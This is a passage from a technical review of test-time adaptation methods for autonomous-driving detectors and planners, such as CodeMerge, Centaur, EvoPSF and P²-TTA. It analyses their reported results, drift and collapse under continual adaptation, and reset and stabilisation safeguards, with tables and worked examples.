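| Lost frames | 8.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 17.5% | 16.5% | 20.6% | 23.3% |

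CodeMerge has the highest mAP in every row. Its gain over the unadapted model ranges from 1.9 points for a camera crash to 12.9 for motion blur, and is only 2.6 points in fog, which does comparatively little damage. Tent improves results for motion blur and snow but worsens them for the other six corruptions.

Much of CodeMerge's lead over MOS comes from the two missing-image faults. Across the six corruptions that only degrade the image, CodeMerge averages 27.5% and MOS 25.6%. When images are missing, CodeMerge averages 10.7% and MOS 5.9%, which is worse than the 8.4% of the unadapted model. Although CodeMerge improves detection under these two faults, SparseDrive's planned paths collided more often after adaptation.

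The tracking scores follow a similar pattern. CodeMerge raised average recall, the share of real objects that the tracker finds, from 23.5% to 29.7%. After adaptation, the tracker still missed about seven in ten objects at this severity.

The abstract of the published paper gives the improvement as 14.9% in NDS, the nuScenes detection score. This doesn't match the preprint's rows, where mean NDS is 33.8% without adaptation, 36.6% with MOS and 40.2% with CodeMerge, a relative gain of 18.9% over no adaptation or 9.7% over MOS. The preprint prints MOS's averages as 20.3% for mAP and 35.5% for NDS, both lower than its own rows give. CodeMerge's relative gain over that printed mAP average is exactly 14.9%, so the abstract may name the wrong metric.

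On lidar, the abstract reports a gain of over 7.6% from nuScenes to KITTI. This is again a relative gain, from an average precision of 54.4% for the best earlier method to 58.5% for CodeMerge. On KITTI-C, the mean rose from 54.7% to 59.0%, while MOS reached 57.5%.

### Where the gain comes from

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the five checkpoints under severe motion blur. The most recent five gave an mAP of 24.8%, five chosen at random gave 27.4%, and the five with the highest leverage scores gave 28.5%. Merging checkpoints from different parts of the drive therefore seems to matter more than selecting them by leverage score. Even random choice beat MOS, which reached 26.1% on the same corruption.

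The remaining 1.1-point advantage of leverage scores may be within the noise. CodeMerge's mAP for motion blur is 27.6% in the main results, about a point lower than in this comparison, although the settings appear to be the same. Changing the length of the fingerprint also changed the mAP without a clear pattern, from 27.5% with 256 numbers to 27.1% with 512, 28.5% with 1,024 and 28.0% with 2,048. Repeated runs with different seeds would show whether leverage scores beat random choice, but the preprint reports only single values.

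Yang and colleagues report that CodeMerge also raised SparseDrive's lane-mapping precision from 20.1% to 28.6% on average, and from 2.5% to 15.6% in snow, without training the mapping module. SparseDrive detects lanes and road users in parallel branches that share the same image features, so a change to the 3D box head alone should not have affected the map. Something in the shared layers must have changed too, possibly the batch-normalisation statistics of the image network, which many training frameworks update automatically whenever a model is in training mode. If so, part of CodeMerge's gain would come from recomputed statistics and not from pseudo-labels or merging. A run with frozen statistics, and another with new statistics but no self-training, would show how much.

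CodeMerge is faster than MOS and uses less memory, but it is still slow. One adaptation run on SparseDrive took 27,359 seconds, compared with 37,619 for MOS, and used 29.9 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 39.4. If a run is one pass through the 6,019 validation frames, CodeMerge takes about 4.5 seconds per frame, nine times the interval between frames. The codebook also keeps every past checkpoint. After a two-hour drive with two updates per second, it would hold 14,400 checkpoints, which would take up about 58 gigabytes if the trained head had a million parameters.

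Yang and colleagues ran most of their camera tests on SparseDrive alone. They say that UniAD and VAD lose so much accuracy on nuScenes-C, more than tenfold, that adaptation training hardly works. This would be expected of self-training, since a model needs to get a fair number of boxes right before it can learn from them.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that in fog the teacher's score for "car" is 0.55 on the real van and 0.62 on a patch of mist. With a threshold of 0.6, the teacher labels the mist as a car and the van as background. If each update moves the student's score 5% of the way towards its label, then after 20 frames, or ten seconds, the mist scores 0.86 and the van 0.20, although they started only 0.07 apart.

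The teacher doesn't correct this, because it moves in the same direction as the student, only more slowly. Averaging protects against brief errors, but a fogged lens or a steady snowfall produces the same error in frame after frame.

The confidence scores won't reveal the problem either, since the model's confidence in both answers has risen in the example. A better check is to perturb the input and see which boxes stay stable. *Better Regression Makes Better Test-Time Adaptive 3D Object Detection* does this with lidar data, discarding pseudo-labels that are unstable when noise is added. Its premise is that the position and size of the box limit accuracy in this task, and that a class score is a poor guide to either. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method raised average precision from 17.9% to 44.6% when adapting from nuScenes to KITTI, a somewhat smaller gain than CoTTA's.

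A second model can also check the labels. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a team whose lidar detector had to work on cars, drones and four-legged robots. A segmentation network refined the detector's pseudo-labels before self-training, and the team then used MOS to merge past checkpoints. The check works best if the two networks make different mistakes, since two networks given the same foggy image may both detect a car that isn't there.

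The car's own motion provides a way to check pseudo-labels without relying on another network. If the car is travelling at 36 kilometres per hour, a parked vehicle ahead should get 5 metres closer between one nuScenes frame and the next, whereas a false detection caused by dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image. Moving vehicles are harder to check this way, because a van that keeps a constant distance ahead also stays in roughly the same place.

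Recall is the most important score in a test with human annotations. With lost frames, Tent reduced the share of objects that SparseDrive's tracker found from 16.4% to 4.1%, and MOS reduced it to 6.2%. The average size error of the boxes rose only from 0.279 to 0.291 with Tent because, like the other box errors in NDS, it excludes every object the model missed.

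## Adapting with signals from the planner

A detector can become more confident, and even more accurate, without making the car's plan safer. This happened when CodeMerge adapted SparseDrive to missing camera images. Three recent methods therefore take part of their training signal from the planner. Centaur reduces the planner's uncertainty, EvoPSF checks how well the model predicted other road users' movements, and P²-TTA compares an earlier plan with where the car went.

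### Confident perception, unsafe plan

Suppose a van is in the car's own lane, but fog causes the detector to place the van's box in the next lane, with a score of 0.55. Entropy minimisation may raise the score to 0.9 and leave the box in the wrong lane, because entropy depends only on the score. The higher score then makes the planner more likely to treat the car's lane as clear.

Improving detection can also make the plan worse. In most end-to-end models, the planner uses the same features as the detector, so an update that improves them for detection may make them less like the features the planner was trained on. In UniAD, Fang and colleagues adapt 25,088 scale and shift values in the perception and shared layers but only 5,120 in the planning layers, so most of the changes affect the plan indirectly.

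Adapting the model for confidence alone barely reduced collisions. Under severe Gaussian noise, Tent with its usual entropy loss lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.95% to 0.94%, a difference of less than one colliding plan out of 6,019.

### How Centaur measures indecision

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) builds on Hydra-MDP, a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths. Hydra-MDP predicts NAVSIM's five subscores for each path, combines them into one score, and picks the path with the highest score.

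Entropy over all 8,192 scores is a poor measure of the planner's uncertainty because many of the paths are near-copies of one another. When the car should clearly go straight, hundreds of almost identical straight paths score well, so the entropy is high even though the decision is easy. Minimising it would push the planner towards directions with fewer near-copies.

Centaur therefore measures entropy over five directions. For each frame, it

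1. draws 100 paths from the list, favouring those that score well on average,
2. picks five of them as anchors: the ones that end furthest left and furthest right, the ones that end about half as far to each side, and the one that ends closest to straight ahead,
3. assigns each of the 100 paths to its nearest anchor,
4. adds up the scores in each group to get a sum Sₐ, and
5. computes the *Cluster Entropy*,

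H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ, with pₐ = Sₐ / S,

where S is the total of the five sums. H is 0 when one direction has the whole score and log 5, or 1.61, when all five are equal.

Suppose the sums from sharp left to sharp right are 2, 6, 10, 20 and 2. The shares are 5%, 15%, 25%, 50% and 5%, and H is 1.28. If gradient descent could adjust the sums directly, each would change in proportion to

−∂H/∂Sₐ = (log pₐ + H) / S.

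This is positive only if pₐ exceeds e⁻ᴴ, the same threshold as for softmax classifiers. Here the threshold is 0.28, so the "slight right" scores rise and all the others fall. If the planner's first choice was a single "slight left" path that scored 0.93, and the best "slight right" path scored 0.90, the update may reverse their order. Sima and colleagues show a similar case at a roundabout, where Hydra-MDP had chosen an isolated high-scoring path to the left, into oncoming traffic.

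The update helps if the isolated high score was a mistake. But if bearing left were the only way around a stopped lorry, the update would make the planner less likely to do it. The number of paths in each group also affects the result, because the formula adds the scores instead of averaging them. Thirty mediocre paths scoring 0.4 each add up to 12, while five good ones scoring 0.9 each add up to only 4.5.

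### Centaur's update

After planning, Centaur computes the gradient of H and stores it in a buffer that holds the last four gradients. Before the next plan, it averages them and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.0001. The car can compute gradients on a separate processor while it keeps planning, since each update uses only frames it has already processed.

The step changes only the score decoder, the last part of the network. Centaur can therefore change how the planner ranks paths, but it can't strengthen a van's features when fog has weakened them.

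The source of the sampling weights in the first step is also unclear. They come from average scores on the test set according to the main text of *Centaur*, but from average scores on the training set according to the supplement. A car would have only the training set, and weights from the test set would give the method information about the answers.

Grouping paths by direction may matter less than the single-run scores suggest. In a single run each, Centaur scored 92.6 on NAVSIM, while a version that grouped paths by their predicted subscores and one that used the entropy over all 100 paths without grouping them both scored 91.8. Over three training runs, grouping by direction averaged 92.10 (standard deviation 0.33) and grouping by subscores averaged 91.87 (standard deviation 0.19), so the difference between them is within the noise.

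Centaur also needs a planner that scores several candidate paths. TransFuser, like UniAD, outputs a single path, so Sima and colleagues trained it with a different loss to make it predict a distribution over paths. This gave them an uncertainty to minimise, but it also means the method can't start from TransFuser's ordinary released weights.

### EvoPSF's targeted updates

Jin and colleagues argue that bad plans usually result from bad predictions of where nearby road users will go, and that the planner's output tends to be uncertain when this happens. EvoPSF uses the planner's entropy to decide when to adapt, but doesn't minimise it.

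At time t, SparseDrive proposes several paths, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. If the entropy of these probabilities is at least 1.7779, EvoPSF

1. selects the 35 objects that receive the most attention from the planner,
2. takes the position that the model predicted for each of them at the next frame,
3. waits for that frame and runs the detector on it, and
4. updates the model to reduce the distance between the predicted and detected positions.

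*Attention* is the set of weights that determines how much each object contributes to the planner's calculation. The loss is

L = Σ (|x̂ⱼ − xⱼ| + |ŷⱼ − yⱼ|),

where the hats mark predicted positions, and the sum covers only selected objects that the detector finds in the next frame with a confidence above 0.5.

Suppose the model predicted that the van would be 30.0 metres ahead and 1.0 metre to the left, and in the next frame the detector places it 28.8 metres ahead and 1.3 metres to the left, with a confidence of 0.8. The van adds 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 to the loss. If the detector's confidence in a cyclist is only 0.4, the cyclist adds nothing, however wrong the prediction was.

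The entropy threshold of 1.7779 is very high if SparseDrive is choosing among six paths, its usual number for a given driving command. The maximum entropy for six paths is 1.792, when all six are equally likely. If the planner gave one path a probability of 24% and the other five 15.2% each, the entropy would be 1.774, just too low to trigger an update.

Thirty-five objects is also a large selection, since an average nuScenes frame contains only 27 vehicles and pedestrians. On many frames the selection must include every real object the model detected, plus some false candidates. The selection probably does more to exclude empty boxes than to identify the few road users that matter.

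### EvoPSF without its safeguards

Jin and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, using a SparseDrive trained in Singapore and tested in Boston on unaltered images.

| Version | mAP | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.120 | 0.89 m | 0.20% |
| Full EvoPSF | 0.121 | 0.857 m | 0.177% |
| No entropy trigger | 0.115 | 0.856 m | 0.182% |
| No object selection | 0.107 | 0.866 m | 0.177% |
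| No confidence filter | 0.020 | 1.126 m | 0.548% |

The confidence filter is essential. Without it, mAP fell from 0.121 to 0.020 and the collision rate rose from 0.177% to 0.548%, nearly three times the unadapted model's rate. This probably happened because the model learned to predict the positions of objects that weren't there.

The trigger and the object selection had almost no effect on the plan. Updating on every frame gave nearly the same position error and took only 2% longer. Using all objects lowered mAP below that of the unadapted model, but the collision rate was the same as with the full method. So the planner did better than without adaptation, even though detection was worse.

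The filter can't remove every bad target, because the prediction and the detection come from the same network. If fog makes the model place the van two metres too far away in both frames, the two positions match and the loss is zero. Like any fixed pseudo-label threshold, the filter also keeps fewer targets in fog, so the method has the least to learn from when detection is weakest.

### P²-TTA's two losses

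P²-TTA combines the confidence of the detector with a check on the plan. Fang and colleagues define the perception loss as the mean entropy of N detection scores,

L_entropy = (1/N) Σ H(qᵢ),

and the planning loss as the squared distance between an earlier plan and the car's observed position,

L_motion = ‖p̂(θ) − p‖².

Here p is the car's position now, and p̂(θ) is the position for this moment that the model plans when it receives the previous frame again with parameters θ. The method minimises

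L = L_entropy + λ L_motion,

with λ set to 1.

Suppose the detector gives a car 0.93, the foggy van 0.55 and an empty patch of road 0.10. Their entropies are 0.25, 0.69 and 0.33, so the perception loss, which is their mean, is 0.42. For the motion loss, take the earlier example of a car that moved 4.2 metres instead of the planned 5.0, and suppose the plan was also 0.3 metres too far to the left. The motion loss is 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, and the total is 1.15.

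If an update raised the van's score to 0.60 and shortened the planned distance to 4.9 metres, the total would fall to about 1.00. Nearly all of that reduction would come from the motion loss, because a single score barely affects the mean entropy. The effect of a single score is much smaller still in UniAD, where Fang and colleagues average over ten class scores for every candidate object in each of six classification branches. With UniAD's usual 900 candidates, that makes 54,000 scores, most of them for objects that aren't there.

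P²-TTA doesn't keep every update. It limits how far each parameter can move from the teacher's value and reverses any update that fails to reduce the motion loss. (This is what "stabilisation" means in the results below.)

P²-TTA needs some changes for other planners. ST-P3 labels each cell of a top-down map instead of scoring objects, so P²-TTA computes the entropy from the map's vehicle and pedestrian probabilities. CoIRL-AD has no perception output with trained probabilities, so P²-TTA uses only the motion loss, and the results for that planner can't show whether combining the two losses helps.

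### What each loss contributes

Fang and colleagues tested the losses separately on UniAD under severe Gaussian noise. The table gives recovery rates.

| Loss | L2 error, without stabilisation | L2 error, with stabilisation | Collisions, without stabilisation | Collisions, with stabilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 11.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 18.9% |
| Motion only | 13.6% | 20.2% | 4.5% | −6.3% |
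| Both | 13.6% | 29.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |

With stabilisation on, the motion loss brought the plans closer to the recorded path but raised the collision rate slightly, from 0.95% to 0.99%, or about two more colliding plans per time horizon. This makes sense because the loss depends only on the car's own position, so a plan can match the car's movement over the last half-second and still lead into a pedestrian two seconds later.

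Entropy had the opposite effect, recovering 18.9% of the increase in collisions but hardly any of the position error. The "entropy only" version with stabilisation still uses the car's motion, though, because its rule for reversing updates compares motion losses. Without stabilisation, entropy recovered only 4.5% of the increase in collisions. The improvement to 18.9% may come largely from reversing updates that made the old plan fit the car's motion less well.

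Fang and colleagues don't report detection scores after adaptation, so it isn't clear whether the entropy loss made UniAD better at detecting road users. The loss may instead have changed the planner's inputs in some other useful way.

The other planners don't show the same division between the losses. On SparseDrive, without stabilisation, the motion loss recovered more of the collisions than the entropy loss did (24.2% against 18.2%). On ST-P3, each loss alone recovered between 26% and 28% of both the position error and the collisions. Using both losses raised collision recovery to 32.1%, and adding stabilisation lowered it to 31.3%.

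UniAD's collision rate was 0.72% with the motion loss weight λ set to 0.1, 0.3 or the default of 1. It rose to 0.82% at 3 and 0.93% at 10, close to the 0.95% without adaptation, so too much weight on the motion loss cancels most of the safety benefit. Position error was lowest at λ = 1.

### When the car misjudges its own motion

The motion loss also depends on accurate measurements of the car's movement. Fang and colleagues tested UniAD with motion blur and added errors in its position and heading. With typical errors of up to 1 metre in position and 2 degrees in heading, adaptation recovered 57.5% to 72.1% of the lost L2 accuracy. With errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, it recovered 3.9%, and with 4 metres and 10 degrees, it made the position error slightly worse.

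The observed motion in this test is the difference between two measured positions, so their errors combine. Two independent errors of 4 metres typically give a combined error of about 5.7 metres, roughly the distance a car covers in half a second at 40 kilometres per hour. Real cars can also use wheel-speed sensors to measure short movements, so a poor satellite signal doesn't have to make the target this inaccurate.

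Even in the worst setting, adaptation reversed 52.4% of the increase in collisions. The motion target was nearly useless in that setting, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a better fit to the car's true movement.

### Comparison with Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA

Fang and colleagues compared P²-TTA with older methods in two tests, both using UniAD under severe Gaussian noise. In the first, every method minimised the same combined loss, adapted the same layers and reset after each scene. In the second, the older methods used their original entropy losses and adapted only the perception layers. Each cell gives the recovery rate for L2 error, then for collisions.

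| Method | Original loss | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 2.3%, 1.5% | 15.6%, 10.5% |
| EATA | 6.8%, 16.7% | 13.5%, 31.8% |
| EATA without its parameter penalty | 9.1%, 9.1% | 6.6%, 32.8% |
| SAR | 4.5%, 13.6% | 15.8%, 10.5% |
| CoTTA | not tested | 2.5%, 19.8% |
| P²-TTA | not applicable | 29.5%, 34.8% |

The shared-loss test isolates how each method filters and limits its updates. P²-TTA had a clearly lower average position error, at 1.25 metres against 1.31 for Tent and SAR. Its collision rate was only negligibly lower, at 0.72% against 0.73% for EATA without its penalty, a difference of less than one plan per time horizon.

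Runs that should be identical differ by more than that. Tent with the shared loss should be the same as P²-TTA without stabilisation, since both only minimise the combined loss. But Tent recovered 10.5% of the collisions and unstabilised P²-TTA recovered 21.2%, a gap of about four plans per horizon. Fang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The difference between the two columns roughly shows what the planning signal adds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the motion loss, because the set of adapted layers also changed. Not every method improved on both measures. SAR's collision recovery was lower with the shared loss, and so was the L2 recovery of EATA without its penalty.

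CoTTA's low L2 recovery doesn't show how its own training signal would perform on a planner. CoTTA normally trains the student on the teacher's averaged predictions, but Fang and colleagues kept only the teacher and the random restoration of weights, and minimised the shared loss instead. In the test with original losses, they replaced CoTTA with a different method, EcoTTA. They did not compare P²-TTA with Centaur or EvoPSF.

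### The dispute over planner entropy

Jin and colleagues object that Centaur may reinforce incorrect decisions. Centaur's update formula supports their concern. Suppose fog hides a stopped van, so the planner gives "forward" 80% of the score, "slight left" 12%, and the other three directions the remaining 8%. Minimising the entropy raises the score for "forward" further, and nothing in the loss reflects the danger of hitting the van.

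Directly minimising the entropy of SparseDrive's planned paths increased both position error and collisions in all six settings tested: ordinary nuScenes, both transfers between cities, and artificial rain, fog and snow. On ordinary nuScenes, the collision rate rose from 0.097% to 0.131%, while EvoPSF lowered it to 0.090%.

However, that baseline differs from Centaur, which leaves the perception layers fixed. The baseline's updates must have affected those layers, because they lowered detection mAP on ordinary nuScenes from 0.415 to 0.396. The two planners also learn their scores differently. Hydra-MDP trains on subscores for collisions and leaving the road, so a group of high-scoring paths is some evidence of safety, while SparseDrive's scores mainly reflect which path a human driver would take.

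In Centaur's favour, Sima and colleagues found that minimising any of four uncertainty measures raised Hydra-MDP's NAVSIM score. Cluster Entropy raised it the most, from 90.3 to 92.6. Most of the gain came from avoiding near misses. They also report that high entropy helps identify failures. An alarm set at an entropy of 0.8, half the maximum, caught 62.8% of the frames where Hydra-MDP failed.

Based on the published accuracy and failure rate, the same alarm would also go off on about 24% of the frames where the planner succeeded, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct. It would miss the 37% of failures where the entropy was below the threshold. The failure in the fog example, with an entropy of 0.72, would be one of these. Sima and colleagues show one such case, in which the planner was so confident in a bad path that the update didn't change its choice.

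(Their definition of failure also needs correcting. They define it as a NAVSIM score of 0 and count 15.6% of frames as failures, but a planner with an average of 90.3 out of 100 can score 0 on at most 9.7% of frames.)

Their other argument is that the usual alternative, replacing an uncertain plan with a predefined safe one, makes the car too cautious. With Cluster Entropy as the alarm, this fallback cut the progress score from 86.5 to 8.2. But at the stated threshold of 0.8, the alarm would go off on only about 30% of frames, and even if the car made no progress on those, the average would be at least 56. The fallback must have replaced far more plans than that threshold implies, so the comparison is weak evidence for adapting the planner.

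Both groups agree that an undecided planner is more likely to fail, and EvoPSF uses this indecision to trigger adaptation. They disagree on whether making the planner more decisive fixes the problem. Centaur's results suggest that it can when the perception features are sound, because Sima and colleagues tested Hydra-MDP, which also uses lidar, on images without added noise or fog. Caution is warranted for a planner that relies only on corrupted camera images, because in the only test under those conditions, the SparseDrive baseline, making the planner more decisive worsened its performance.

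On recorded drives, P²-TTA's motion loss can correct a confident mistake. If the recorded driver slowed down for the van, the loss pushes the model towards a slower plan, even if the detector missed the van. This correction largely disappears when the model is driving.

A direct test of the dispute would adapt the same planner on the same corrupted drives using Centaur's grouped entropy, ordinary planner entropy and EvoPSF's loss separately, updating only the score decoder each time.

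## Preventing drift, collapse and manipulation

In continual adaptation, a bad update affects every later frame until something corrects it. Image classifiers that adapt this way often improve at first and later become less accurate than the source model. Tests on nuScenes can't show whether planners do the same, because each scene lasts about 20 seconds and Fang and colleagues reset the parameters between scenes.

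### How small errors compound

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, reproduced the process with a simple classifier. Its inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, A and B, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier estimates the mean of each class and assigns each number to the class that fits better. After each batch of ten numbers, it moves each estimate 5% of the way towards the average of the numbers just assigned to that class.

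The classifier stayed accurate when it used its own labels. Hoang and colleagues then changed 10% of its correct B labels to A. Those numbers lie near 2, so relabelling them moved A's centre to the right. The boundary between the classes moved right too, so the classifier itself began to label some B numbers as A, which moved the centre further. Eventually it assigned every number to A, whose centre had moved to 1, the average of the whole stream.

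In a real classifier, similar classes tend to merge first. When Hoang and colleagues repeatedly adapted a model to CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in ten classes, it ended up labelling almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes. A driving detector might likewise confuse lorries with buses before it confuses cars with pedestrians.

### Evidence from long streams

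*RDumb* introduced the Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark to test whether adaptation lasts. Each stream contains 7.5 million ImageNet photographs, with two overlapping corruptions whose strengths change gradually. At one update per batch of 64, a model updates about 117,000 times over a stream. A car that updated its model twice a second would reach that number in about 16 hours of driving.

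The table gives the mean accuracy of a ResNet-50 at the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its parameter penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

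Recomputing the statistics for each batch helped at every level, and it can't drift because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. CoTTA and EATA without its penalty fell far below the unadapted model on the Medium streams, although both had clearly beaten it on an older benchmark a tenth as long. EATA with its penalty did not collapse on the ResNet, but on a vision transformer it fell to 38.5% on the Medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

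Hoang and colleagues instead ran models through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class often close together, as in a video. They tested RoTTA, a teacher–student method designed for such streams. On CIFAR-10-C, its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 46.2% on the seventh, worse than the source model's 43.5%, and to 70.3% on the twentieth. On ImageNet-C, its error fell from 68.3% to 61.8% over the first three passes, so a test that ended there would have shown only improvement. The error then rose above the source model's 82.0% on the seventh pass and reached 99.6% on the twentieth.

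Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same weakness in other methods. They tested four teacher–student methods on five long streams, with batches of 10 and 64 images. In 21 of the 40 cases, average accuracy was at least one percentage point below the source model's. Thirteen of those cases used batches of 10, which are closer to the few images a car has at once.

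PeTTA, a method built for long streams, has produced contradictory results on CCC. Hoang and colleagues, who developed it, reported an average accuracy of 36%, compared with 17% for the source model. Sójka and colleagues measured about 13.5%, below the source model's 16.8%. The settings must have differed in some important way, so developers should repeat a long-stream test on their own model before relying on a published result.

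### Warning signs without labels

*Falling class diversity* is the most direct sign of collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average a model's logits over a batch, turn them into probabilities p with a softmax, and calculate

concentration = Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where k runs over the classes. The result is 0 if one class takes all the probability and −2.30 if ten classes share it equally. If "car" has 50% and nine other classes share the rest, the concentration is −1.79. If "car" has 90%, it is −0.54. Lim and colleagues treat a value above the model's own running average as a sign of approaching collapse. They report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy on the Hard CCC streams (presumably with the sign reversed, since concentration should rise as accuracy falls).

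On the road, though, the model's predictions also become more concentrated in a few classes when the car joins a motorway full of other cars, so a driving system would have to compare them with what it normally detects on that kind of road, or with the source model's predictions for the same frame.

*Rising confidence* is harder to interpret because entropy minimisation raises confidence by design. Only an extreme value, like the near-zero entropy that triggers SAR's reset, clearly suggests collapse.

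*Distance from the source model* can refer to the weights or to the features they produce. *RDumb* found that weights kept growing under entropy minimisation, but that they grew explosively only after accuracy had already collapsed. PeTTA measures the features instead. For each class it calculates

γ = 1 − exp(−d²),

where d is the distance between the class's recent average features and its average on source images, scaled by the spread of the source features. At a distance of 0.5, γ is 0.22, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.63. PeTTA averages γ over the predicted classes, strengthens the pull towards the source weights in proportion to it, and multiplies the teacher's update rate by 1 − γ. At a distance of 1, the teacher therefore moves at 37% of its normal speed. But fog changes the features even if the weights haven't moved, so a large distance may reflect the weather and not drift.

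*Jumps in planned paths* are a warning sign specific to driving. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can compare the positions they give for the same moment. Suppose one plan puts the car 0.2 metres left of the lane's centre two seconds from now, and the next plan, made half a second later, puts it 1.5 metres to the right at that same moment. The weights may have changed for the worse, or a cyclist may have appeared. Running the source model on both frames would help to distinguish these cases, but it takes extra computation. A smoother path can also be less accurate. In one of Fang and colleagues' failure cases, adaptation made the path smoother but increased its L2 error.

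Before release, developers still have labels, so they can use a better measure, the number of images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. Sójka and colleagues found that with CoTTA this number kept rising from one pass to the next, even on streams where CoTTA's average accuracy was still high.

### When to reset, and how much

A full reset removes all accumulated errors, but also everything useful the model has learned during adaptation. In *RDumb*, accuracy on a set of corruptions reserved for tuning was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Within that range, resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting too rarely.

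The underlying adaptation method took about 200 updates to reach its best accuracy. At two updates per second, a car would spend 100 seconds readapting after each reset, and would reset about every eight minutes. A nuScenes scene, with about 40 frames, would end before such a method had reached its peak, let alone begun to decline. (P²-TTA adapts faster, with most of its gains on UniAD arriving within the first 15 frames.)

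Lim and colleagues reset only when concentration rises above its running average, and only part of the network. The share of layers they reset is

r = r₀ + λ × (concentration − running average),

where r₀ is a minimum share and λ a fixed scaling factor. They start from the output, because earlier work found that damage from wrong labels appears there first. If r is 0.5 in a network with 15 layers, the last eight return to their source values. In a model like UniAD, whose last layers plan the path, this order would restore the planner first and might leave damaged perception layers in place.

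They report a relative gain of 44% over the best earlier method on the Hard CCC streams, but accuracy there is so low that this may amount to only a few percentage points. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy or the distribution of its predictions changes sharply. This raised accuracy on the Medium streams by 2 to 3 percentage points over resetting at fixed intervals.

### Staying close to the source model

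Other methods instead pull the model slightly back toward its original weights at every step. In the *RDumb* tests, CoTTA restored a random 0.1% of its weights per update, which wasn't enough to prevent its accuracy from declining. EATA's penalty on parameter changes worked better. It lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8% on the shorter benchmark, because it also slows useful adaptation, but raised it from 1.1% to 35.4% on the Medium CCC streams.

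A moving-average teacher protects against drift less than it appears to. With α at 0.999, the source weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and only 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, and it produces the labels used to train the next student.

Sójka and colleagues therefore froze the teacher at the source weights (α = 1) and let only the student adapt. The number of cases at least a point below the source model fell from 21 to 3. The student still learns because it has to match the teacher across different versions of the same image. It usually became more accurate than the teacher.

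Freezing the teacher or updating it very slowly makes adaptation slower and more limited. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. A slowly updated teacher (α = 0.9999) did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100, so the best choice depends on how long the model will run without a reset.

In Sójka and colleagues' averages for batches of 64, three of the four methods with a frozen teacher scored between 44.5% and 46.1%, slightly less than the 46.4% from recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. The fourth, a version of AdaContrast, reached 50.4%. Resetting every 1,000 updates gave the highest average, 53.3%.

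### One step of P²-TTA

Suppose P²-TTA is adapting a scale parameter that is 1.012 in the student and 1.010 in the teacher. On a new frame, the method

1. *proposes* an update with Adam, which moves the parameter to 1.021,
2. *clips* it to within 0.005 of the teacher, which allows values from 1.005 to 1.015, so the parameter becomes 1.015,
3. *rechecks* the past plan by running the previous frame through the model with the old and the new parameters, and
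4. *accepts* the update if the new parameters bring that plan closer to the car's observed motion, or otherwise *restores* the old ones.

In the earlier example, the car moved 4.2 metres. With the old parameters, the model plans 5.0 metres for that half-second, a loss of 0.8² = 0.64. If it plans 4.9 metres with the new ones, the loss falls to 0.49 and the method keeps the updated value of 1.015. The teacher then moves to 0.8 × 1.010 + 0.2 × 1.015 = 1.011. If the new parameters instead give 5.1 metres, the loss rises to 0.81, so the method restores the old value of 1.012 and Adam's previous internal state, and the teacher moves only to 1.0104. The car's next plan uses whichever parameters remain.

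The 0.005 cap affects ordinary updates as well as extreme ones. Adam's first step moves almost every parameter by about the learning rate of 0.01, twice the permitted distance. After that, the permitted range moves only as fast as the teacher, which covers a fifth of the distance to the student on each frame. A parameter constantly pushed in one direction can therefore move by about 0.001 per frame.

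The cap lets a parameter change by roughly 0.04 over a nuScenes scene, but by 1.0 over 1,000 frames, or about eight minutes. Scale parameters usually start training at 1, so a change of 1.0 could double a feature or remove it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the cap does not limit the total distance from the source weights. Over a long drive, only the rollback check could stop a parameter from drifting this far, and it uses a single past plan.

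### What the safeguards contribute

Fang and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time on UniAD, under severe Gaussian noise.

| Version | L2 recovery | Collision rate | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.5% | 0.72% | 34.8% |
| No moving average | 12.8% | 0.85% | 15.2% |
| No clipping | 15.2% | 0.92% | 4.5% |
| No rollback | 21.5% | 0.96% | −1.5% |
| None of the three | 13.6% | 0.81% | 21.2% |

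Without rollback, the collision rate was slightly higher than the 0.95% of the unadapted model. The difference from the full method is about 14 colliding plans per time horizon. Rollback matters less for position error, even though the check measures position and uses no information about other road users.

Unexpectedly, removing all three safeguards raised the collision rate less than removing any one of them. The version with no safeguards had about nine fewer colliding plans per horizon than the version that lacked only rollback. Either the safeguards depend on one another in a way that Fang and colleagues don't explain, or the collision counts are too noisy to rank them. The table is better evidence for using all three together than for any claim about which one matters most.

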